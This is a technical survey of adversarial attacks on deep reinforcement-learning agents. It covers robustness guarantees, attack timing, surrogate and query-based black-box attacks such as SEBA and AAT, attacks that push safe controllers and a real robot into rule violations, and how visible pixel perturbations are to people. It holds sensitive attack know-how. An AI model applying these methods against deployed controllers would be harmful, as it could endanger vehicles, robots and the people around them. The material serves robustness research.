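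The limit depends on how far the attacker can shift the agent's action probabilities. The total variation distance D_TV measures this shift as half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. If an attack changes the probabilities of three actions from 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the distance is (0.10 + 0.08 + 0.02)/2 = 0.10. The distance is 0 when nothing changes and at most 1.

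If V(s) is the expected discounted return from state s without an attack and Ṽ(s) is the same quantity under the worst possible attack, then for every state

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ α × max D_TV,

with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R_max.

The maximum is taken over all states and all permitted observations, and R_max is the largest absolute reward the agent can receive in one step. Raising the l2 budget adds observations to B(s), so the largest shift cannot shrink. If no permitted perturbation changes the agent's behaviour in any state, the limit on lost reward is zero.

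In practice, the limit is usually far too high to be informative. In Pong, where R_max is 1, setting γ = 0.99 makes the fraction γ/(1 − γ)² equal to 9,900 and α equal to 19,802. A shift of 0.10 in a single state therefore gives a limit of about 1,980 points, although an attack can never lower an agent's score by more than 42 points in a game of Pong. The limit falls below 42 only if every permitted perturbation in every state shifts the probabilities by at most about 0.002 (all calculated from the formula).

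The result is worse for a DQN agent, whose action probabilities are always 0 or 1, so the distance is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it flips. If the attacker can flip the action in just one state, the limit rises from zero to 19,802, even if the ball is on the other side of the screen and the flip doesn't reduce the reward.

The limit is this loose because it applies the largest shift found in any state to every state and allows for the largest possible reward at every step. It also leaves out whether the choice of action matters. The formula is more useful as a guide to training, since it shows which quantity to keep small.

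Zhang and colleagues also calculated the share of actions in Atari games that were guaranteed not to change under any perturbation within the budget. For an ordinary DQN agent, the share was zero in all four games. It was also zero for a Pong agent they had trained to resist perturbations, but that agent still scored 21 under PGD, so an agent without this guarantee is not necessarily easy to defeat.

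### Guaranteeing a return for the whole episode

A guarantee for each action is stricter than it needs to be, because a Pong agent can make many wrong moves and still win the point. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, guarantee the return directly. They give the attacker one l2 budget, B, for the whole episode:

√(‖η₁‖² + ‖η₂‖² + …) ≤ B,

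where η_t is the perturbation at step t. The attacker can spend this budget evenly or save it for critical moments, and can adapt to everything the agent has done so far.

For its part, the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value before choosing an action. Suppose that without an attack it reaches a certain return with a probability of at least p. Under any attack within the budget, the probability of reaching that return is at least

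Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If p is 0.99, the guaranteed probability is 0.91 when B equals σ, 0.63 when it is twice σ and 0.25 when it is three times σ.

The formula works because the agent adds noise to every observation. A clean observation and a slightly altered one then produce overlapping ranges of inputs, so the agent cannot respond very differently to the two. Researchers had already used this argument for image classifiers. It is harder to apply to a game, because the agent's actions reveal something about the noise it has just added, and the attacker can use this to adjust the next perturbation. Kumar and colleagues prove that this does not weaken the guarantee, because in the worst case an adaptive attacker does no more damage than one who uses the whole perturbation budget on a single value of the first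 observation. They also construct a one-step game in which an attack reaches the limit exactly, so a stronger guarantee would need further assumptions about the game.

Kumar and colleagues calculated guarantees from 10,000 episodes per agent in four environments. Their version of Pong ended after one point, or about 100 steps. In Pong and CartPole, the return guaranteed to the smoothed agents against any attack was higher than the return that undefended agents achieved under an actual attack. The smoothed agents did much better under attack than guaranteed, but the researchers could not tell whether the guarantees were too low for these games or their attack was too weak.

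The guarantee covers much smaller perturbations than most attacks use. Changing each of 100 frames by an l2 norm of 0.8, the size that defeated Zhao and colleagues' Pong agent, gives a total l2 norm, B, of 8. For B to equal σ, the agent would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 8 to pixels whose brightness ranges from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues' attack with ε = 0.001 changes each frame by 0.084, for a total of 0.84 over 100 frames, which would still require very strong noise (calculated from the papers' figures).

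Kumar and colleagues report that their guarantees do not scale with the length of the game. Twenty-one rounds of Pong take about 2,100 frames, so an attacker who spreads the budget B evenly can change each frame by only B/46, compared with B/10 in one round (calculated). A guarantee for a fixed B therefore covers only weaker sustained attacks in longer games.

Other researchers developed similar guarantees at about the same time. *CROP* (2021) adds noise along the whole episode to derive lower limits on the average return and on chosen percentiles of it. It also derives an absolute lower limit by smoothing each state separately. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) obtains tighter guarantees than an earlier method as the l2 budget increases, especially in the game Freeway. The improvement shrinks as the agent adds more noise. More noise also makes the agent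 more robust, but too much lowers its return.

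## Aiming at lost reward instead of the next action

Most of the attacks described so far try to change the target agent's next action, but some of these changes don't reduce its reward. An attacker who wants to lower the return can wait for moments when a wrong action would lose the agent a lot of reward, or train a model to estimate how much reward the agent will lose and use that model to shape the perturbations.

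### Choosing the moment

*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) treats the timing of attacks as an optimisation problem. At each step of an episode, the attacker chooses a perturbation δ_t and a switch b_t, which is 1 to attack and 0 to wait. The agent then receives s_t + b_tδ_t instead of the true observation s_t. The attacker tries to minimise the agent's expected return while attacking at no more than Γ steps. An exact search is infeasible for an Atari game, because an episode of L steps has 2^L possible settings of the switches and every attack changes the observations that follow.

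Lin and colleagues use a simple rule instead, which is to attack when the agent strongly prefers one action to another. They measure the preference as

c(s) = max π(a|s) − min π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a and the maximum and minimum run over all actions. The attacker perturbs the observation if c(s) reaches a threshold β. For a DQN agent, a softmax with a temperature of 1 first turns the Q-values into probabilities. With the Q-values from the earlier Pong example, 0.7, 0.1 and −0.5, c is 0.54 − 0.16 = 0.38. With Q-values of 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, c is only 0.007. If β is 0.3, the attacker perturbs the first observation and lets the second pass.

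In one example from Pong, a perturbation at step 84, with the ball near the paddle, changes the agent's move from up to down, and the agent misses. A perturbation at step 25, with the ball far away, has no effect on the score.

The researchers tested the rule on DQN and A3C agents in five Atari games. They computed each perturbation from the agent's own network with the Carlini–Wagner method, targeting the action the agent ranked lowest and limiting the perturbation's l-infinity norm to 0.007. On average, attacking a quarter of the steps lowered the reward as much as attacking all of them.

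The measure depends on the scale of the rewards. If a game awarded 100 times as many points, the near-tie above would become 70, 69 and 68, and c would rise from 0.007 to 0.58 (calculated from the formula), although the decision matters no more than before. An attacker would have to adjust the temperature or the threshold for each game.

The rule also tends to select the actions that are hardest to flip, because it favours large gaps between the scores. An attacker with the agent's own gradients may still flip them within a small budget, but one who works through a surrogate may be unable to flip the actions at the moments worth attacking.

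He and colleagues included this kind of timed attack in their 2026 experiments. The table gives the DQN agent's average return. In the black-box columns, the attacker used a substitute agent.

| Game | No attack | Fast gradient, white-box | Timed, white-box | Fast gradient, black-box | Timed, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 356 | 34 | 58 | 118 | 68 |
| Chopper Command | 3,556 | 401 | 1,181 | 2,015 | 2,754 |
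| Pong | 19.8 | −20.3 | −17.9 | 18.4 | 18.1 |

With full access, the timed attack did less damage in all three games, which He and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of finding the critical moments. Through a substitute, it did more damage than the fast gradient attack in Breakout, less in Chopper Command and almost none in Pong. Good timing does not help if the perturbation doesn't transfer to the target agent. The paper does not report what share of the steps the timed attack altered, so readers can't work out from the table how much damage each perturbation did. Its results for another game, Qbert, are unreliable because the white-box and black-box averages are identical for every method and agent.

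An attacker can also alter frames on a fixed schedule. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, includes attacks on every n-th frame to find the lowest frequency that destabilises the agent. Such agents keep a running summary of past observations, so one altered frame may continue to affect decisions after clean frames arrive.

### Timing an attack from recordings

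Lin and colleagues' rule requires the target's action probabilities or Q-values, which an eavesdropper can't record. An imitation model also outputs action probabilities, but they are a poor guide to how much the choice of action affects later reward. If the model gives "up" a probability of 0.99, the agent reliably moves up in that situation, but it may do so even when any other move would work equally well. Inkawhich and colleagues make a similar point, that a model trained on only one policy's behavior has had no chance to learn by trial and error which actions the later rewards depended on.

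Their alternative combines two models trained on the recordings. One takes a frame and an action and predicts the next frame. The other is the value predictor, which estimates the future reward from a single observation. At each step, the attacker

1. predicts the next frame once for every possible action,
2. estimates the value of each predicted frame,
3. passes these values through a softmax and subtracts the smallest result from the largest, and
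4. perturbs the current observation if the difference reaches the threshold β.

The perturbation itself comes from the imitation model's gradient. The attacker must be able to read rewards as well as observations and actions.

Inkawhich and colleagues tested the method on DQN and PPO agents over 30,000 steps. It did markedly better than perturbing at random moments with the same gradients, but worse than Lin and colleagues' rule applied to an agent retrained in the environment. That attack also used the retrained agent's gradients, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better timing from that of better perturbations.

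The researchers blame the value predictor, whose estimates vary a lot. Looking only one step ahead probably makes the problem worse. One wrong move in Pong shifts the paddle by only a few pixels, so the predicted frames look nearly the same, and a small error in their estimated values can hide the difference.

### Training an adversary to choose

In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu use a second reinforcement-learning agent, the adversary, to decide when to perturb the target's observations. The adversary trains in the attacker's copy of the environment. In CartPole, it is a DQN that at each step either leaves the observation alone or perturbs it to make the target take the worst available action. The attacker doesn't have the target's Q-values, so it treats the action with the lowest Q-value in the surrogate as the worst. The attacker has trained this surrogate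 by Q-learning from demonstrations.

The adversary receives a reward of 0 for waiting and −1 for each perturbation. At the end of the episode, it also receives the difference between the highest possible score, 500, and the target's score. If the pole falls after 9 steps and the adversary has perturbed 7 of them, its total reward is 500 − 9 − 7 = 484.

The trained adversary ended episodes almost immediately against all three types of target. The last column of this table is calculated from the others, assuming a maximum of 500 points.

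| Target | Observations in the log | Points lost | Perturbations per episode | Share of steps perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5,000 | 491 | 7.1 | 77% |
| DQN | 1,000 | 486 | 10.6 | 77% |
| A2C | 5,000 | 491 | 8.5 | 93% |
| A2C | 1,000 | 487 | 6.2 | 49% |
| PPO2 | 5,000 | 490 | 8.7 | 89% |
| PPO2 | 1,000 | 478 | 7.3 | 33% |

With the longest log, the adversary made seven perturbations in episodes of only nine or ten steps, so it perturbed most steps and the attack was not sparse. Its reward encourages this because it loses one point for each perturbation and one for each extra step the target survives. Skipping a perturbation therefore raises its total reward only if doing so prolongs the episode by less than one step on average. A larger penalty per perturbation would have tested the adversary's timing more severely.

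These results also assume that every perturbation succeeds, so the target took the intended action whenever the adversary chose to attack. The experiment therefore shows that the surrogate's Q-values are good enough to pick harmful actions, but not that the attacker can cause those actions by altering observations. The paper's transfer test, described earlier, suggests that this would often fail. With 1,000 observations of the DQN agent, the attacker changed the target's action at less than 1 per cent of the steps, yet the table lists 486 points for an attack based on the same log.

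### Affecting a later action

An attacker can wait for the right moment only if they can still alter the observation then. Zhao and colleagues consider an attacker who has to act early. In their example, someone who wants to crash an autonomous truck carrying explosive fuel may prefer the crash to happen five seconds after the attack, so that they have time to get away. Altering a single frame also gives a detector less evidence than constant noise does.

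The time-bomb attack uses the surrogate that predicts the next ten actions. To affect the action n steps ahead, the attacker takes the surrogate's output for that step, computes the gradient of the loss on that output with respect to the current observation, and perturbs only that observation.

With an l-infinity budget of 0.3, an attempt counted as a success if the agent's action at the chosen step changed at all. The researchers trained the surrogate on a DQN agent and attacked A2C and Rainbow agents, so the attacker had no recordings of the agents it attacked. The attack worked better against A2C than against Rainbow, and better in Space Invaders than in Pong. With budgets above 0.7, which allow a pixel to go from black to fairly bright, the success rate exceeded 70 per cent for all agents and games.

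In the truck example, the attacker has to plan a particular accident, which takes much more than changing the agent's action. A surrogate trained on undisturbed games gives little help with that.

Lin and colleagues had already tried something closer to this in 2017 with their "enchanting" attack, which steers an agent towards a chosen situation. The attacker trains a network to predict future frames from a sequence of actions, then samples 2,000 sequences and keeps the 400 whose predicted final frames are closest to the desired one. The attacker draws new samples based on these 400 to improve the plan, perturbs the current frame so that the agent takes the first planned action, and then plans again from the next frame.

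In three of the five games, the agent reached the chosen situation in more than 70 per cent of attempts when the plan covered fewer than 40 steps. The attack did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the frames are harder to predict. The researchers generated the target situations by playing random actions from the starting point, so each was reachable but not necessarily harmful.

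The planning needs no information about the target, but the perturbations came from the target's own network, so this was a white-box attack.

### Learning what a perturbation costs

SEBA, which Huang and colleagues published in 2025, perturbs every observation instead of choosing when to attack. (This is a different group from the one that ran the 2017 Atari experiments.) The attacker trains a generator network that takes a clean observation s and outputs a perturbation. The attacker then limits the perturbation to 8/255 per pixel and adds it to s, giving the altered observation s′.

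A value model, Q(s′, a), tells the generator how well it is doing. It estimates the discounted reward that the target will collect after receiving s′ and taking action a, if the attack continues. Its training loss is

½[Q(s′, a) − y]², with y = r + γQ(s′_next, a_next),

where r is the reward that followed. In ordinary Q-learning, a_next would be the best available action. Here it is the action that the target takes when it receives the next altered observation, because the attacker wants to know what the target will earn, not what a perfect player could earn.

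A third network, the discriminator, outputs the probability D that an observation is clean. Its loss is

−ln D(s) − ln[1 − D(s′)],

which is low when it recognises both clean and altered frames. The generator minimises

−ln D(s′) + λQ(s′, a),

with λ = 1. The first term rewards frames that pass as clean, and the second rewards frames that precede low returns. Suppose a change to the generator lowers D from 0.5 to 0.3 and Q from 5 to 4. The first term rises from 0.69 to 1.20, but the total falls from 5.69 to 5.20, so training favours the change even though the frame has become easier to recognise.

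In each of 20 rounds, the attacker trains the value model for 5,000 steps with the generator and discriminator fixed, then trains those two networks for 5,000 steps with the value model fixed.

The attacker can't compute gradients through the target's choice of action, so the value model takes the action as a fixed input. Its gradient therefore points towards observations that resemble those preceding low rewards, but doesn't directly identify observations that would make the target choose a worse action. Inkawhich and colleagues' value predictor has the same weakness. SEBA's advantage may be that its value model trains on games played under attack, where the frames appear together with the target's reactions and the resulting loss of reward.

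An ablation, in which the researchers changed one part of the method at a time, supports this explanation. Training the value model on clean observations instead of altered ones raised the target's return in Walker Walk, a simulated walking task, from 36 to 118. That is still far below the 944 the agent normally collects. Removing the discriminator barely affected the returns. It mainly changed an image-distance score, which measures how much altered frames differ from clean ones.

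### SEBA's results

The main targets were agents that control simulated bodies from camera images, with continuous actions. Huang and colleagues compared SEBA with attacks that use the target's own network, with the same l-infinity budget for all of them. These are average returns over ten random seeds:

| Task | No attack | PGD, white-box | Largest action change, white-box | SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
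| Cheetah Run | 859 | 151 | 29 | 1.6 |
| Walker Walk | 944 | 343 | 150 | 36 |
| Walker Run | 718 | 118 | 39 | 17 |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 232 | 26 | 0.3 |
| Hopper Stand | 850 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

In four tasks, the black-box attack did more damage than either attack with full access. This is possible because the white-box attacks change the current action as much as possible, while SEBA's generator trains on an estimate of future reward. In Hopper Stand, where a one-legged body has to stay upright, all three attacks did about equally well, probably because almost any large error makes it fall.

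The comparison doesn't include random noise, which came close to trained attacks in some earlier experiments. Square Attack, which searches through random square patterns, gives a rough idea of what noise might do. Within the same budget, it cut the return on Cheetah Run to 183 but left the return on Reacher Hard unchanged at 871, so noise alone is unlikely to explain SEBA's result on Reacher Hard.

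SEBA can also push an action into a chosen range. The researchers picked one component of the action, such as the force at one joint, and a target range covering a tenth of its possible values. The component fell within that range in 91 to 99 per cent of steps under SEBA, compared with 37 to 77 per cent under PGD.

Against Atari agents trained with Rainbow, SEBA was strong but no longer the strongest attack. It lowered the average return from 34 to 10 in Freeway, from 8,858 to 982 in Alien, and from 21 to 3 in Pong, where the agent still won on average. PA-AD, a white-box attack that uses reinforcement learning to choose the direction of each perturbation, lowered the same Pong agent's average return to −21.

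### Queries instead of recordings

SEBA needs to see how the target responds to frames the attacker has made, but it doesn't need access to the target's weights. Training took 160,000 environment steps and 800,000 queries to the target for each simulated body, and half as many of both for each Atari game. During the attack, the generator makes no queries, while the query-based methods Square Attack and SimBA use 202 and 400 per step, respectively.

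A world model reduces the number of environment steps the attacker needs. It compresses each frame into a short code and predicts the next code and the reward from the preceding codes and actions. Its loss is the negative log-probability of the correct code plus the squared error in the reward. For every real step, the attacker generates four simulated ones. Training took 160,000 environment steps with the world model and 800,000 without it, and the damage to the target was similar. Both versions required 800,000 queries to the target, because it still has to choose an action on every simulated frame.

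SEBA needs a different kind of access from an attack that uses recordings, but not necessarily more data. By the earlier estimate, Inkawhich and colleagues' imitation model trained on about 5.3 million recorded steps, more than six times as many as SEBA's queries. Their attacker only had to eavesdrop, whereas SEBA's has to choose the target's inputs. SEBA's training steps in the real environment also damage the target's performance, which an operator might notice. The method therefore suits someone who can run a private copy of the agent but can't read its weights, such as the buyer of a robot with locked software, rather than someone tapping a network cable.

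AAT, a transformer by He and colleagues, instead learns from a set of earlier attacks. It estimates each perturbation's advantage, which is how much better the outcome is for the attacker than the average outcome in the same situation. To keep a few extreme estimates from dominating, it replaces an advantage A with A/(1 + λ|A|). With λ = 1, advantages of 1 and 100 become 0.5 and 0.99.

AAT's training episodes have to include some successful attacks. In Seaquest, the DQN agent normally scored 2,385. AAT cut this to 360 after training on episodes in which a fast gradient attack had removed more than 80 per cent of the reward, and to 367 after training on episodes with losses of 50 to 80 per cent. After AAT trained on random perturbations that had removed at most half of the reward, the agent still scored 2,326.

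In a football simulator, gradient attacks on the next action often made the player lose the ball. AAT, which aims at lost reward, tended to make the player pass to an opponent, leading to goals for the other side.

### Causing unsafe behaviour

Lost reward is an imperfect measure of harm. A delivery robot that speeds may collect more reward than one that keeps to the limit. Fan and colleagues therefore try to raise the safety cost, the number of steps at which a controller breaks a rule such as a speed limit or a boundary. They attack controllers trained to earn reward while keeping this cost low.

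The attacker has the 20 recorded episodes (6,000 steps in most of the tasks) and is not told the safety rules. It also trains its own policy in the matching environment, with access to the task's rewards.

The attacker infers what counts as unsafe by comparing the recordings with this learner's behaviour. It trains a scoring network, c, with a squared-error loss to output −1 for situations from the safe recordings and +1 for situations the learner gets into. It then trains the learner to earn reward while avoiding high scores, and updates c with the learner's new behaviour. After two rounds, the learner becomes the surrogate policy, π. The attacker also trains another network, f, on the recordings to predict the next observation from the current observation and an action.

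At each step, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

c(f(o, π(o + δ))),

where o is the clean observation. From the inside out, the surrogate chooses an action based on the altered observation, f predicts where that action would lead from the true situation, and c scores how unsafe the result looks. The perturbation can raise the score only by changing the surrogate's action. SEBA's value model offers no such guarantee, because an altered frame can lower its estimate without any change of action. The search takes 25 small steps within an l-infinity budget, using only the attacker's own three networks.

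The researchers tested the attack on simulated cars and drones that had to follow a circle or a corridor, and on a car in the driving simulator MetaDrive. At the largest budget shown for each task, the average number of violations per episode rose as follows:

| Task | Budget | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.20 | 1.1 | 124.8 |
| CarRun | 0.20 | 0.1 | 256.6 |
| DroneCircle | 0.05 | 0.2 | 54.8 |
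| DroneRun | 0.20 | 0.0 | 256.1 |
| MetaDrive | 0.007 | 0.01 | 11.9 |

Episodes lasted at most 300 steps in the first four tasks and 1,001 in MetaDrive. Each budget is in the units of its task's sensors, so comparing budgets across tasks doesn't show which controller was most robust.

The reward showed little sign of the attacks. In MetaDrive, the average return was between 247 and 256 under attack and 257 without it. In DroneRun, raising the attack budget increased both the violations, from 9 to 256, and the return, from 829 to 964. Counting violations can also mislead, because a crash ends the episode and stops the count. At larger budgets in DroneCircle, the share of steps with a violation kept rising, but the total fell because 94 per cent of episodes ended early.

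Across five tasks and three budgets, the attack caused more violations than random noise in 12 of 15 cases. The exceptions were CarRun at the smallest budget and DroneRun at the two smaller ones. In seven cases, it also beat two attacks that used the target's own estimates of reward and safety cost.

In another test, Fan and colleagues trained the attacker's networks on one controller's recordings and attacked a different controller for the same task, using 11 pairs and three budgets. The median number of violations was 1.03 times the number with the target's own recordings. In CarRun, some attacks that had failed with the target's own recordings succeeded with another controller's. At a budget of 0.10, violations rose from 4.9 to 102 for one target and from 0 to 130 for another. Fan and colleagues did not test whether the attack carries over to a different task or to a vehicle that handles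 differently.

They also attacked a small real robot driving on an indoor track. Its controller receives 128 numbers summarising the camera image, plus the robot's speed and rate of turn. The attacker changed each of these 130 numbers by up to 0.1, which assumes the attacker has compromised a computer between the camera and the controller. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs, after a median of 93 steps. It stayed on the track in all 5 runs with random noise of the same l-infinity size and in all 20 runs without an attack.

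The robot test also compares the two aims. Two other attacks used the same surrogate but tried to change its action as much as possible, without regard to safety. Together they drove the robot off the track in 10 of 25 runs. With the target's own gradients, attacks with each aim succeeded in five of five runs. The samples are small, but they suggest the choice of aim matters more when the attacker has to use a surrogate.

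## Why a person may not see the change

Zhao and colleagues write that perturbations computed on their surrogate "can be imperceptible by humans". Their evidence is a single Pong frame, printed before and after the attack, and they did not test any viewers. The perturbation changed the agent's action, although no pixel changed by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Whether a person would notice the perturbation depends on its size in grey levels, its pattern, the image behind it and how large the frame appears.

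### From norms to grey levels

Most screens and image files use 256 grey levels, numbered from 0 to 255. On this scale, no pixel in Zhao and colleagues' frame changed by more than 2.55 levels. The l2 norm of 0.62 corresponds to an average change of about 1.9 levels per pixel, using the earlier conversion.

The same conversion gives very different results for other attacks in this literature:

| Perturbation | l-infinity norm or budget | Largest change, in grey levels |
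|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, ε = 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.26 |
| Zhang and colleagues, DQN agent in Pong | 1/255 | 1 |
| Zhao and colleagues, example frame | 0.01 | 2.55 |
| Inkawhich and colleagues, example frame | 0.03 | 7.65 |
| SEBA | 8/255 | 8 |
| Zhao and colleagues, delayed attack | 0.3 | 76.5 |

Zhao and colleagues' attack on the Space Invaders agent needed to change each pixel by about 12 levels on average. Their delayed attack, which alters one frame to change a later action, could change a pixel by 76 levels, enough to turn black into a clearly visible dark grey. The claim that people cannot see the changes is therefore plausible for the Pong example, doubtful for Space Invaders and implausible for the delayed attack.

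Converting a perturbation budget to grey levels requires knowing the pixel scale. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed an image classifier's decision with a budget of 0.007. This was about one grey level on the scale their network used, but would be 1.8 levels on a scale from 0 to 1.

### How small changes add up

A unit in a neural network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes n pixels by ε each, always in the direction that raises the sum, and the weights average m in size, the sum rises by εmn, as Goodfellow and colleagues show. With 3,840 pixels (the earlier estimate for the Pong frame), ε = 0.01 and weights of size 0.01, it rises by about 0.38. If the same pixels changed up or down at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the sum would typically shift by about 0.006.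 Choosing the direction of each change therefore makes the effect on the unit about 62 times as large, without changing any pixel by more than ε.

Both versions are faint speckle and may look much the same to a person, because the eye does not apply the network's weights. When neighbouring pixels change in opposite directions by small enough amounts, the changes blur together. Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary picture.

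*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) disputes their explanation, arguing that a larger image also increases the unit's ordinary response, so the ratio of the perturbation's effect to that response stays the same. Enlarging the images in a test set did not make the classifier easier to fool. In support of the explanation, *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures before training, the l1 norm of the input gradient grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

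The two results rest on different assumptions. The first assumes that the distribution of weights stays fixed as the image grows, while standard ways of initialising a network give it smaller weights when it has more inputs. The disagreement is about what happens as images get larger, but an Atari agent's frames stay at 84 by 84 pixels. The perturbation also only has to close the gap between two actions, which may be small, rather than match the unit's whole response.

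### Changes too small to store

The smallest effective perturbations in Huang and colleagues' white-box tests are invisible on an ordinary screen. An l-infinity budget of 0.001 often cut the agent's return by half or more, but it changes each pixel by at most about a quarter of a grey level. An 8-bit image stores only whole levels, so if the attack raises a pixel from 100 to 100.255, rounding brings it back to 100. Every pixel rounds back in this way, so the saved frame is identical to the original.

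Rounding also erases the attack. If the clean frame holds whole levels, rounding removes every change smaller than half a level, or 0.00196 on the 0-to-1 scale. The attacker therefore has to add the perturbation after the agent's software converts the frame to decimals and before the network reads it, which normally means inside the agent's own program. Someone who can write to that program's memory may well be able to copy the network's weights too, and would then not need a surrogate.

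An attacker who intervenes earlier in the pipeline faces a stricter limit. If the wireless camera feed in Inkawhich and colleagues' vehicle example uses 8-bit values, anyone who intercepts it can change a pixel only by whole levels, and lossy compression may alter those changes. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) describes the same obstacle for image classifiers. A deployed classifier takes whole-number pixels and converts them to decimals itself, so an attacker who computes a perturbation in decimals must first turn the result back into a valid image.

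How pixel values are converted to whole levels also matters. *DMS* (2024) lists three methods: rounding up, cutting off the decimals and rounding to the nearest level. Cutting off the decimals would turn 99.745 into 99, so Huang and colleagues' quarter-level decreases would become full-level decreases and their increases would disappear. If the attack lowered the values of half the altered pixels, the average change would be about twice the intended size (calculated).

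Attackers can plan for rounding. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner round the finished image and, if this weakens the attack, try to restore it by changing one pixel at a time. This search never failed in their experiments, but they could test each change on the target network. A black-box attacker would have to test on the surrogate, and attacking an agent in a live game leaves little time for a search. *DMS* is faster because it uses the gradient to choose which way to round each pixel.

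Larger perturbations survive rounding more easily. The 2.55-level perturbation in Zhao and colleagues' Pong frame rounds to 3. An attacker who must stay within the budget of 0.01 can use 2 levels instead, but loses about a fifth of the effect. Even a single level can be enough, as in Zhang and colleagues' white-box attack on a Pong agent.

### Contrast and fineness

Once a change is large enough for a screen to show, its visibility depends on contrast. Campbell and Robson (1968), in *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*, measured how much contrast people need in order to see a pattern of light and dark stripes. They defined contrast as

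(L_max − L_min) / (2 × L_mean),

where L is luminance, the amount of light coming from the surface. The viewer, who was one of the two researchers, adjusted the contrast until the stripes were barely detectable.

How easily a person sees stripes depends strongly on how fine they are. Vision scientists measure fineness in cycles per degree, the number of light-dark pairs that fit into one degree of the visual field. A thumbnail at arm's length covers between one and two degrees. Campbell and Robson were most sensitive at about 4 cycles per degree when the pattern was two degrees wide, and their sensitivity fell rapidly for finer stripes.

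Campbell and Robson also found that people can miss the fine parts of a pattern while seeing the rest. Stripes with sharp edges are mathematically a sum of one smooth wave and several finer, weaker ones. At 8 cycles per degree, one of the researchers could not tell sharp-edged stripes from smooth ones until the contrast was about 40 times the level at which stripes first became visible. Below that, the finer waves were too faint to see. They concluded that the visual system has separate mechanisms for different ranges of fineness, and that each part of a pattern has to reach its own threshold.

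People need very little contrast to see patterns at the fineness they see best. Legge and Foley (1980), in *Contrast masking in human vision*, tested three people with stripes of 2 cycles per degree of visual angle. The participants could detect a contrast of about 0.3 per cent when the pattern was six degrees wide, but needed about 0.5 per cent when it was 0.75 degrees wide.

A change of a few grey levels produces a contrast above these thresholds. On a typical screen, luminance rises roughly with the grey level to the power of 2.2, so stripes that alternate δ levels above and below a background of level v have a contrast of about 2.2δ/v. At v = 90, a change of 1.9 levels, the average in Zhao and colleagues' frame, gives a contrast of 4.6 per cent, and a change of one level gives 2.4 per cent. Either should be easy to see in broad stripes on a plain background, so a perturbation of this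 size can stay hidden only if most of it is very fine detail.

The size of the displayed frame then matters. The finest stripes an 84-pixel frame can hold are one pixel wide, or 42 cycles across the frame. *Visual masking in natural scenes*, a study of what people can detect in photographs, used patches of 85 by 85 pixels that were 1.9 degrees wide. At that size, the finest stripes in a Pong frame have about 22 cycles per degree, well beyond the range people see best. Viewed from 60 centimetres away, such a frame is 2 centimetres wide. If someone enlarges it to 11 centimetres, the same stripes have 4 cycles per degree, which is at Campbell and Robson's peak (calculated). Enlarging the frame therefore makes the noise much easier to see without changing its norm.

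### Equal norms, unequal visibility

The norm of a change does not depend on where the changed pixels are. The table shows three changes to a Pong frame that all have an l2 norm of 0.62. Its figures are for a frame 1.9 degrees wide.

| Change | Amount per altered pixel | Cycles per degree |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes one pixel wide, alternately lighter and darker | 1.9 levels | 22 |
| Stripes seven pixels wide, alternately lighter and darker | 1.9 levels | 3.2 |
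| One square of 4 by 4 pixels, lighter than the background | 40 levels | not a repeating pattern |

The first two contain the same changes in a different order, so their l1 and l-infinity norms are also equal. On a background of level 90, the wide stripes have 9 to 16 times the contrast that Legge and Foley's viewers needed to detect a pattern of similar fineness. The narrow stripes are much harder to see. The square looks like a faint second ball, much like the one Huang and colleagues' l1 attack added.

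A perturbation with a large norm can also go unnoticed. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slightly rotated or shifted image, which looks almost the same to a person but is far from the original in any of these norms. In Pong, suppose a paddle is a line eight pixels tall that differs from the background by half the brightness range. Moving it sideways by one pixel changes 16 pixels by 0.5 each, which gives an l2 norm of 2.0. This is more than three times the norm of Zhao and colleagues' perturbation, but someone who had not seen the original would be unlikely to notice the shift.

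Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, confirmed the mismatch between a change's norm and its visibility by having 42 viewers increase a change to a photograph until they could just see it. On a picture of a macaw, viewers noticed noise from a PGD attack at an average change of about 2.0 levels. When every value in the picture moved towards mid-grey by the same amount, they didn't notice until the change reached 8.5 levels, with an l2 norm more than four times that of the noise. Both averages were calculated from the reported norms.

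Viewers noticed a change to a square in the middle of a panda picture at 6 levels, but noticed a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. The whole-picture change was harder to see even though it altered more pixels, possibly because the square had a visible edge. Changes were also easier to see around a cat's eyes, where altering 288 colour values became noticeable at 37 levels, compared with 62 when the same number of changes were scattered at random.

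The last result is relevant to Pong, where perturbations under an l2 budget tend to concentrate around the ball and paddles. Players watch the ball, so the pixels that matter most to the agent may also be the ones a person is most likely to look at.

Vision researchers account for these differences by weighting the parts of a pattern before adding them up, which the l2 norm does not do. Watson and Ahumada (2005), in *A standard model for foveal detection of spatial contrast*, fitted models to 16 people's detection thresholds for 43 patterns. The models include a contrast sensitivity function, which gives more weight to patterns with a level of detail that people see well. They also account for where in the visual field the pattern falls.

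### Why plain dark backgrounds hide noise badly

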